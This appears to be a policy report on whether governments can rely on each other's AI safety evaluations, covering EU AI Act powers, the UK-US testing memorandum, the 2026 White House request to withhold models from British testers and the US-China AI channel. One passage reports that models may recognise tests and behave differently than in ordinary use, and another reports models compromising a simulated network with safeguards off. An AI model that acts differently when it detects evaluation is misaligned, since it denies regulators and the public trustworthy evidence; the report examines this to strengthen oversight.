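The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) stresses that small changes in an evaluation's design can significantly affect its results. The cybersecurity findings are more mixed, since several changes had little effect, which is moderately good news for recognition. But the institutes had agreed on a baseline first, and an evaluation from another country would usually arrive without one.

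Seah and colleagues also explain that the exercise was meant to improve methods, and that the models' results were secondary. It shows that institutes can run the same test, but none of them had to rely on another's verdict.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used a version of Cybench built by CAISI, the American institute. An American representative attended the Vancouver meeting where the network published the results, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

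Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests in the third exercise, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, which Singapore ran. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose this role. An institute that has never run such a test will find it hard to tell whether another's result is sound, so its recognition would be closer to deference than to informed trust.

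### What the institutes agreed in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus and five open questions that the network published in February 2026. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state an evaluation's purpose, describe its methods well enough for others to repeat it, and estimate the uncertainty of its results. They had not agreed on how far to standardise reports, what information to share, or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them.

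In July the network published its first guide, *Best Practice* (2026), for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model makes a person more capable of doing harm, or how to interpret results. Interpretation is the step between accepting data and accepting a conclusion.

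The guide shows why two institutes that follow the same good practice might still report different scores for the same model. Evaluators should always grade answers by the same criteria. But if they want to know the most a model can do, they may adapt their instructions to each model, because a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about its abilities. The scores might then differ because one institute found better instructions.

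The agreed principles also conflict with secrecy. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, but would let evaluators withhold dangerous material such as biological or cyber test data and methods for defeating safeguards (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). This is sensible, but it means that other governments may have the least access to the tests they most need to check. One way around this would be to let a few cleared officials from the other side inspect the full test, as European inspectorates let FDA staff observe their audits.

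### What EU law allows

EU law requires independent organisations, called notified bodies, to check some products before sale. Under *Article 39* of the EU's AI Act, a foreign organisation may do this work if the EU has an agreement with its country and the organisation meets the EU's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Under *Recital 127*, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

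These provisions would be useful to an American laboratory that wanted to compete with European ones in certifying, say, an AI system for identifying people. They do not cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 39 is in the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have their own chapter.

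The EU-US trade statement of August 2025 does not provide for mutual recognition of AI safety evaluations. It promises mutual recognition of car standards and wider cooperation on standards, but it mentions AI in connection with European purchases of American chips, not the testing of models. It is also a political statement, not the agreement that Article 39 requires.

For general-purpose models, the main provision is the European Commission's *Article 92*, which empowers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate them. The office may do so to check whether a developer complies with the law, if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, especially after an alert from the AI Act's panel of independent scientists. According to *Article 92* from the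 Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, the power has applied since 2 August 2026.

When the European Commission evaluates an AI model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. It would learn less from an American test carried out with less access than it could from its own evaluation.

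Article 92 does not mention foreign test results, but it lets the AI Office evaluate a model for compliance only if the information the office already has is insufficient. A developer could supply an American report as part of that information, so the office could use foreign evidence without a recognition agreement.

Developers can also use outside evaluators under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act. The Code generally calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. According to the network's guide, the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, to measure what they claim to measure, and to show what would happen outside the test.

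The EU has not yet decided who counts as a qualified evaluator. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have. Until the AI Office writes those requirements, an American evaluator cannot show that it meets them or an equivalent standard.

### What the American side can offer

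CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Its predecessor announced the first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024.

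President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a framework to test whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the framework by its deadline, but companies can choose whether to take part.

Private auditors may soon be a second source of American evidence. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that set four commitments but no deadlines. The White House published deadlines on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it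 should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies have not promised a date for the auditors to finish. The pledge has no legal force, whereas the same companies can be fined up to 3% of global turnover under EU rules, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). Safe Harbor was also voluntary, but the FTC could act against companies that joined and broke their promises.

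The AI Office could still treat the auditors' reports as evidence if they describe what the auditors tested, what access they had and what they found. The office would learn little about the model from a report that only certifies that a company followed its own standards.

### One American test in Europe

The hotel group in Lisbon now runs its guest chat service on an American model. The AI Office is checking whether the developer has addressed the risk of criminals using the model for hacking. The developer sends the office an American test report concluding that the model's safeguards hold. Should the office rely on that report?

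The first difficulty is the tester's independence. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. An auditor hired under the White House accord would have such a contract. CAISI does not work for the developers, but it depends on them for access to their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

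These rules concern independence from companies, but in the data cases the Court of Justice cared about independence from the government, where CAISI is weaker. The Commerce Secretary sets its tasks, and in February 2026 NIST said the aims of its work in the network were to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Neither fact is evidence that officials would hide a bad result, but the court rejected the Privacy Shield ombudsperson without such evidence. After Slaughter, it is doubtful that Congress could protect the head of a testing agency from dismissal if the agency also enforced rules.

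The AI Office does not have to certify CAISI as independent before reading its report, because the rules on experts apply to people the Commission appoints. When the office receives a report as information, doubts about the tester affect how much weight the report deserves. The office can reduce those doubts by asking for the logs and repeating part of the test.

Whether the AI Office has a legal basis for using American evaluations depends largely on how it uses them. It could examine the American data and reach its own conclusion under its ordinary powers, without a treaty. Adopting the American conclusion without checking it would repeat the Commission's mistake with Safe Harbor. A standing promise to accept American conclusions would be harder to justify, because no provision for general-purpose models authorises it.

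Redress works differently here than in the data cases. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see much of the file. The hotel group, which built its service on the model, can complain to the AI Office as a "downstream provider". The guest has no such right. If the office relies on the American report and does nothing, there may be no decision for her to ask a court to annul. One person would therefore find it much harder to overturn an AI recognition arrangement than an adequacy decision. The drawback is that a wrong decision to trust a test could go unchallenged for longer, unless the scientific panel raised an alert.

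The Commission can deal with changed circumstances more easily here. It can close its proceedings against a developer and reopen them if its information turns out to be incomplete, incorrect or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market while it investigates, much as EASA could ground the 737 MAX. But the rules do not cover changes in the tester. If a new Commerce Secretary ended CAISI's work on hacking, or most of its experts left, the American reports might continue but be based on less testing or expertise. Adan and colleagues count institutional continuity, along with the ability to run and repeat tests, as a condition of independent evaluation. A recognition agreement would need to require each side to tell the other about such changes.

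### Conditions must travel with a result

An adequacy decision describes a country's laws and institutions, whereas the result of an AI evaluation describes what one model did under one set of conditions. The result can mislead anyone who does not know those conditions.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute disclosed that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models extra starting access. A regulator that received only the headline might conclude that any customer could use the released models to break into a well-defended company, which the test did not examine.

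For the AI Office to use an American result, the record would need to include at least:

- the exact version of the model and the date of the test
- the evaluators' access, and whether safeguards were on
- the instructions, tools, settings and number of attempts
- who or what graded the answers, and how often human graders agreed
- known faults, and anything the evaluators withheld.

Even a complete record leaves a problem that medicine inspectors do not have. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) examines what happens when models recognise a test and behave differently than they do in ordinary use. If a model recognised an American test as artificial, a good result would be weak evidence of how it treats hotel guests in Lisbon. A second institute repeating the test would get the same misleading result, so agreement between two countries offers little reassurance unless their tests differ.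 To make tests harder to recognise, Seah and colleagues recommend realistic tasks and tools.

To recognise each other's evaluations, officials need similar tests so they can compare results, but they also need different ones to catch the weaknesses of any single test. They could get both by agreeing on a common baseline and letting each institute add its own tests, as they did in the cybersecurity part of the third exercise.

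### Results go out of date

Four years may pass between reviews of an adequacy decision. AI developers replace their main models far more often than that, and may change a model without renaming it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that companies often build on models that others maintain and may update without notice. The hotel group's chat service might pass every check in May and be running on a slightly different version of its model by June.

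Tests also become less useful over time. According to the network's guide, a test becomes "saturated" when the best models all score too highly for evaluators to tell them apart. The questions may also have been in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Evaluators can reduce that risk by keeping questions private, but this makes the questions harder for a foreign institute to check.

An evaluation result can become outdated even when neither the model nor the test has changed. Evaluators look for the instructions and tools that bring out a model's full ability, and someone may later find better ones. A finding that a model cannot do something is therefore always provisional, while a finding that it can do something dangerous usually remains true of that version. Any agreement to accept conclusions would need to set an expiry date for reassuring results, which should normally lapse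 sooner if there is a new version of the model.

### Where recognition could start

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that developers will not want to give each institute access in a different way or wait through several evaluations that produce the same evidence. Recognition would therefore have the industry support that the 1998 electrical annex lacked.

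The governments' interests match less well. The EU can require access to a model, while Washington only invites companies to take part in testing. American developers would save time if the AI Office accepted American results, but European developers would gain little if CAISI accepted European ones, because they can already decline CAISI's tests. The US government would therefore need something else in return, such as European testing staff, access to European results, or fewer demands on its companies.

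A modest first step would be the shared register proposed in *The Evaluation Differential*, in which institutes in several countries would record which safety claims have been audited, by which institution and under what restrictions. Nobody would have to accept the audits' conclusions, but officials in Brussels could see which American results existed before deciding what to test. Comparable evidence also has support outside the network, which does not include China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based organisation with contributors from several countries, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce evidence others can compare and review.

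Governments could also recognise alarming results before reassuring ones. If CAISI found that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, the AI Office could agree to open its own evaluation on the basis of that finding alone. If the finding were wrong, perhaps because of a setup error, the developer and the office would lose the time needed for another test. Wrongly accepting an American finding that a model is safe could leave a dangerous model on the European market until someone noticed the harm.

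## What do today's bilateral AI agreements rest on?

Today's bilateral AI agreements rest mostly on the goodwill of the governments that made them. They are memoranda, separate press statements and, in one case, a spoken understanding, so courts have almost nothing to strike down. But a president can set one aside without signing anything. The White House came close to doing so in September 2026, when it asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

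### The UK-US memorandum

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between them. It took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the institutes "intend to" do:

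- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information about all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

The phrase "intend to" is typical of a non-binding arrangement, and the UK-US memorandum's only measurable target is one joint test. The summary mentions no end date, notice period for leaving or way to settle disputes. Donelan told Parliament about the memorandum two weeks later in a written statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), in which she did not ask for a vote.

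The condition about contracts matters because the American institute tests models under agreements with their developers. If an agreement with OpenAI requires secrecy, the institute cannot share the details with London.

The official accounts differ on whether the memorandum covers access to AI models. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* said the two institutes would "share model access". The government's summary, Donelan's statement and the Commerce Department's release mention only sharing information. The institute may have been describing what it hoped for.

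The memorandum concerns what the two institutes give each other, but Britain's institute gets unreleased models from the companies. They have let it test the models voluntarily, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). No British law requires them to do so.

Cooperation soon went further than the memorandum required. In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This was much more useful than testing models already on sale, but the two governments had not promised to continue such tests.

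The partnership also outlasted the governments that created it. Britain's Conservatives lost power in July 2024 and President Biden left office in January 2025. Both institutes then dropped "safety" from their names and concentrated more on security, but they kept working together. The memorandum had held up well politically until the White House intervened.

### What the White House asked for

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

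The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. The senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Asked to justify this, the official said, "Because they're American companies," and described the request as the policy for every new frontier model.

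Anthropic had already restricted one model, Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations." It said it was working with the government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged that his testers did not have the model.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. President Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations that day.

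The effect on British testers depended on the model. Once a model is on sale, they can buy access, but they lose the chance to warn the government or the developer before release. They could not buy access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

The security argument has some force. A model that is good at finding software flaws gives whoever has it first a head start, and American officials would want to fix their own systems before others could test them. But the delay also kept a close ally from learning about the same flaws in its own systems. Sharing the model may not have been the main security risk. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

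### On what authority?

The White House made a request, not a legal order. The official who explained it to Politico cited a policy and the companies' nationality but no law. The National Cyber Director advises the president and coordinates government agencies but has no general power to regulate companies. American testing is also voluntary.

The request fitted a wider change that summer. In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the users through two cybersecurity programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official said that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to a repost of the CNBC article, *The Trump administration is now dictating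 access to frontier AI models* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

Both accounts can be true, because a government can decide who gets a model without issuing formal approvals, provided companies do what it asks. Anthropic had reason to take requests seriously, because the government had blocked it earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg.

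An informal request is also hard to challenge. A company could sue over a formal order that exceeded the government's powers, and a judge would have a document to examine. American courts sometimes treat official pressure as unlawful coercion. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed against a New York official accused of pressing insurers to cut ties with a gun-rights group. But that case concerned free speech, and a company would have to be willing to sue a government whose cooperation it needs. Britain could not have sued under the memorandum, which gave it no right to the models.

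The European Commission would have been in a stronger position, because the AI Act lets it demand access. But the Act applies only to models that developers place on the EU market, so it would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1 either.

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cited the newspaper's report that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this privately. Access would cover unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

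Butcher calls the original measure a "ban" and writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. The Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), describes a decision that "requested" them not to share. The milder wording matches what officials told Politico.

There is less evidence for the reversal than for the request. Reuters attributed the reversal to the Telegraph alone and had received no response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. Later testing by the British institute offers some support. Its December results came from two OpenAI models with their safeguards off. Ordinary customers cannot turn these off, so OpenAI must have given the institute special access, but the results do not show whether it did so before releasing the models.

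Seventeen days passed between the two newspaper reports. Britain got its access back far more quickly than Schrems got his rulings, but only through lobbying. The White House made no public promise not to repeat the request, and Britain gained no right to be consulted first.

Narayan planned to argue in a speech on 12 October that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, while President Trump argues that they should largely do so. This puts the British government in the awkward position of criticising the policy of the administration on which its testers' access depends.

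### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have promised each other much less. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before President Biden left office. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. The two sides had not yet settled the dates, participants or agenda.

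Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The Chinese one, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), devotes three sentences to AI. The two sides would:

- establish a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits"
- hold the next exchange in November 2026
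- establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The next item on the list is the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The White House also used the phrase "bilateral communication channel", according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). So the two governments agree on the main point but differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese text uses only "AI".

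The choice of words could matter if either side uses the channel. Chatbot fraud is plainly an AI incident, but few people would call it a superintelligence incident. The Chinese text does not define an incident, name the office that will answer, or set a date for the channel to open. If an AI agent running on an American company's servers attacked a bank in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have to decide during the attack whether it counted, whom to contact and how much to reveal.

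Governments have written such arrangements more precisely before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and an annex to their memorandum specified the equipment at each end and the route of the cable. The hotline has lasted more than sixty years.

A channel also fails if one side stops answering. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon. The same could happen to an AI channel, most probably during a crisis.

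Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful. He said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel also requires little trust. Neither government has to rely on the other's courts, regulators or testers, as the EU does in the data frameworks, and each only has to believe that the other's messages are worth reading.

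The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It could be more detailed than anything the governments have published on AI.

### What Shenzhen put in writing

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", a general principle that does not mention military decisions.

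*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Even its scope is unclear. Bessent's version covers all military decisions that use AI, which would include planning fuel deliveries, while Udinmwen's TechRadar article describes a rule that AI should not launch major strikes on its own. Bessent also did not explain what being "involved" requires. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision, but may have had little influence on it.

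An earlier understanding was narrower and more formal. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that statement in its account of their meeting. Anyone can quote it to a later administration, whereas the Shenzhen understanding depends on what Bessent told a television interviewer.

The wider US-China relationship may not support much more. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw new American restrictions on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats to the truce. The Treasury Secretary leads the American delegation and also handles trade talks with China, so a tariff dispute could easily interrupt the AI discussions.

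### The US-UK technology deal

Trade has already interrupted AI cooperation between allies. In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. They promised, among other things, to advance the partnership between their AI institutes. The memorandum was not legally binding, and its start depended on progress on a separate trade deal.

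In December 2025 Washington suspended work on the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal. American officials were frustrated with the trade talks, particularly with Britain's tax on digital services and its food safety rules. None of these issues concerned the testing of AI models. The negotiators of the 1998 EU-US mutual recognition agreement made a similar mistake when they let the annex on electrical goods hold up the one on telecommunications.

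Britain also has a memorandum with Australia. It is less exposed to this kind of pressure, because neither government has much leverage over the other on AI. But neither controls the American companies that make the leading models, so they cannot guarantee each other access to those models.

### How each agreement could end

The table compares these arrangements with the EU's adequacy decision for the United States.

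| Arrangement | Court ruling | Executive reversal | Change of government | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU adequacy decision | Main risk; ended two earlier frameworks | The Commission can suspend it but has been slow to act | A new US president can weaken the safeguards behind it | Can stay in force while protection declines |
| UK-US testing memorandum | Very unlikely; it gives nobody enforceable rights | Either side can stop cooperating without notice | Survived one in each country | Serious risk; few measurable commitments |
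| British testers' access to American models | Unlikely; no formal order to challenge | Happened in September 2026 | A new president could restrict it again | Companies could simply stop offering models |
| US-UK technology deal | Very unlikely | Happened in December 2025 | Either government could drop it | Possible while trade disputes continue |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Very unlikely | Either side can stop answering | A new president could abandon it | Happened to the 2024 talks |

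An adequacy decision carries more legal risk than the UK-US memorandum because it affects the Lisbon guest's own messages, which gives her grounds for complaint. The memorandum does not change what any private person may do, so if the British institute failed to test a model that later harmed her, she would have no decision to challenge.

Courts could still become involved. If a government banned a model because of a foreign test, the developer could sue over the ban. If Washington replaced its request with a formal export restriction, a company could challenge the restriction. In both cases, the court would review the domestic measure, not the international arrangement.

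A memorandum on AI testing carries less legal risk than the data frameworks, but no lawsuit can force a government to improve it as Schrems's cases improved the frameworks. The public learned about the September request because two people spoke to Politico. If they had not, Britain might have lost access to several more models before anyone outside the two governments and the companies noticed.

The arrangements also differ in who would defend them. Thousands of companies rely on the Data Privacy Framework, but few would lose anything if British testers lost access to AI models, and a developer might even save time. The institute's main defenders are therefore officials and ministers, who may need American help with more urgent matters.

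### Proposals for a wider pact

Several governments want to replace these bilateral agreements with something broader. At the United Nations in September, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards. The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the US midterm elections in November.

The White House remains the main obstacle. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi took opposite positions in public on 19 November. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The midterms do not change who negotiates for the United States, and any law Congress passed to support a pact would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A European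 agreement with a future administration is more plausible than one with this one, but the next president does not take office until January 2029.

Finland and Norway have launched an initiative for an international body to monitor AI. Its value would depend on what it could inspect. If it relied on public information and whatever companies chose to share, it could start quickly, and no government would have to give up any power. But a request like the one that stopped Britain's testers in September could also stop its work. A body with a right to examine unreleased models would need binding commitments from the countries where developers work, today mainly the United States and China. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under legally binding agreements with individual states.

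Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board. The G20 created that board in 2009 after the financial crisis, and Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired it from 2011 to 2018. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, so it is no more binding than the AI memoranda. The board has had influence because its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators that can act under their own laws. For example, it publishes a list each year of the banks whose failure would do most damage to the world economy, and national regulators require those banks to hold more capital.

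A similar board for AI could publish a list of the models that most need testing. The AI Office in Brussels could then use its powers to evaluate the ones on sale in Europe, while CAISI in Washington would still have to ask the developers for permission.

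## How far does the comparison hold, and what would make an AI agreement last?

Like the EU-US data agreements, AI agreements are at risk when one government relies on another's agencies, because those agencies can change. The comparison is weaker for lawsuits, which ended both failed data frameworks but would threaten few AI agreements. An AI testing agreement would probably last longest if each partner kept enough staff and model access to run its own tests, and could stop relying on one tester without ending the rest of the agreement.

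### Who could sue over an AI agreement?

AI safety agreements mostly protect the public from harms that could affect anyone, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. Few people would have the kind of personal stake that the hotel guest in Lisbon has in her own messages. A person harmed by a model would normally sue its developer, not the governments that tested it. Even that can be difficult in the United States, where Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that it may be hard to establish standing over many potential AI harms.

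Some people would have a better chance:

- **Developers** could challenge a ban or fine that relied on a foreign test. They could also object if testers passed their trade secrets to another government.
- **Competitors** could argue that a regulator had let a foreign rival off with a weaker test. EU courts would first ask whether the decision concerned them directly and individually, which a close rival could show more easily than an ordinary user.
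- **Users** could sue if testers exchanged logs of real conversations. That would be a transfer of personal data, so the guest could complain much as Schrems did.

Stricter agreements would create more potential plaintiffs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It would ban large training runs and make countries stop researchers from publishing or teaching prohibited work. American researchers could argue that this violates their freedom of speech, and a treaty cannot override the US Constitution. The law on this question is unsettled. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped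 the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

No court can strike down the understanding between the United States and China, because there is no legal act to annul.

### What three data frameworks can't tell us

The EU-US frameworks are good evidence of how an arrangement can fail, but poor evidence of how often arrangements fail. There have been only three, all between the same two partners, and the two failures were not independent. The same court struck down both, Schrems was a party to both cases, and American surveillance was central to both rulings.

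Data kept flowing after each ruling that invalidated a framework because companies switched to contracts and other legal routes. Companies also pressed for a replacement each time, since their business depends on sending data across the Atlantic. Few companies depend on government safety tests in that way, so this record is less reassuring for AI agreements. If a testing agreement ended, developers would keep releasing models, and the testing would be the part most likely to stop.

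AI also changes much faster than courts work. Schrems I took 27 months from complaint to ruling. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. At that pace, Chinese developers would match the American models available at the start of such a case long before it ended. A court can still protect a right after two years, but a ruling on one model's safety test may be of little use by then.

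### Statutes and named agencies

Promises are harder for a president to withdraw when they are in a statute, which is why Europeans kept their right to sue under the Judicial Redress Act in 2017. An AI statute could give developers an express right to share unreleased models with listed allied institutes. Under such a law, the White House could still have made its September request to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies could have cited the law in reply.

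Passing a statute takes time and votes, and lawmakers may attach conditions, as Congress did when it tied Europeans' right to sue to commercial data transfers. Courts can still undo statutory protections, as the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC showed.

An agreement could also describe the functions it needs instead of naming agencies, as the 1998 medicines annex did for inspectorates. An AI agreement could require a body that has access to unreleased models, can repeat a test and is free to report a bad result. Such wording would still apply if an agency were renamed or merged.

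If an agreement described regulators by function instead of naming them, someone would have to keep checking which bodies qualified, and the FDA needed five years to assess the EU's member states. Functional wording also wouldn't help if the function itself disappeared. If the Commission's 2023 decision had referred to "an independent regulator" instead of the FTC, the ruling on the FTC would have caused the same problem. Naming agencies can also work, as in the EU-US aviation agreement, which names EASA and the FAA and has been in force since 2011.

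### A body that hears complaints

The Data Protection Review Court helped the third framework survive its first challenge. A similar body for AI could hear from a developer who thought a test was unfair, an institute whose partner had refused it access, or an employee who knew that a company had hidden a result. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect such employees, along with contractors, officials and relatives who help them.

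The body would handle trade secrets and dangerous test material, so it might have to give complainants the same uninformative reply that the Lisbon guest would receive. People could also challenge its rulings in court. Formal independence may not last, as the dismissals from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board showed.

The agreements on medicines and aircraft have lasted without a complaint body for individuals. An AI testing agreement may not need one to survive, but it would need some way for bad news to reach the partner government. In September, there was no formal procedure for informing Britain of a breach.

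### Review dates and automatic triggers

The Commission's decision on Britain had an expiry date, so officials had to examine British law again before extending the decision. Its decision on the United States has no expiry date, so it stays in force if the Commission does nothing. Reviews alone seem weak, since two of them left Safe Harbor in place.

Expiry dates carry their own risks. Finke points out that developers who expect limits on AI to lapse can prepare to expand as soon as the limits end, and that lobbyists can organise around a known date. The deadline may also fall during an unrelated dispute, as it did for Section 702.

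An automatic trigger responds to events instead of dates. The European Commission has no deadline for assessing the FTC ruling, whereas the medicines annex gives the two sides 30 days to resolve a doubt. An AI agreement could list the triggering events, such as a government dismissing the head of its testing institute, ending the institute's work on cyberattacks, or asking companies to withhold models from a partner.

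A trigger would apply to serious and harmless changes alike, and developers could lose recognition over politics they had no part in. The 1998 agreement had a similar problem when its link to the electrical annex held up telecommunications equipment. A safer trigger would leave the decision to the partner, which would have 30 days to state publicly whether it still relied on the other side's tests, and why.

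### Fallbacks and partial withdrawal

Standard contractual clauses kept data moving after both judgments. They also somewhat reduced the pressure on the two governments to fix the underlying problem, and shifted the work of assessing American law to companies. The fine on Meta showed that a fallback is of little use if it has the same weakness as the arrangement it replaces.

For AI testing, the fallback is being able to run the test oneself. That takes staff, computers and access to the model. The AI Office can demand that access for models on the EU market, but Britain's testers cannot, so they had no fallback for Mythos 5.1. Keeping this capacity is expensive, which reduces the savings that make recognition attractive.

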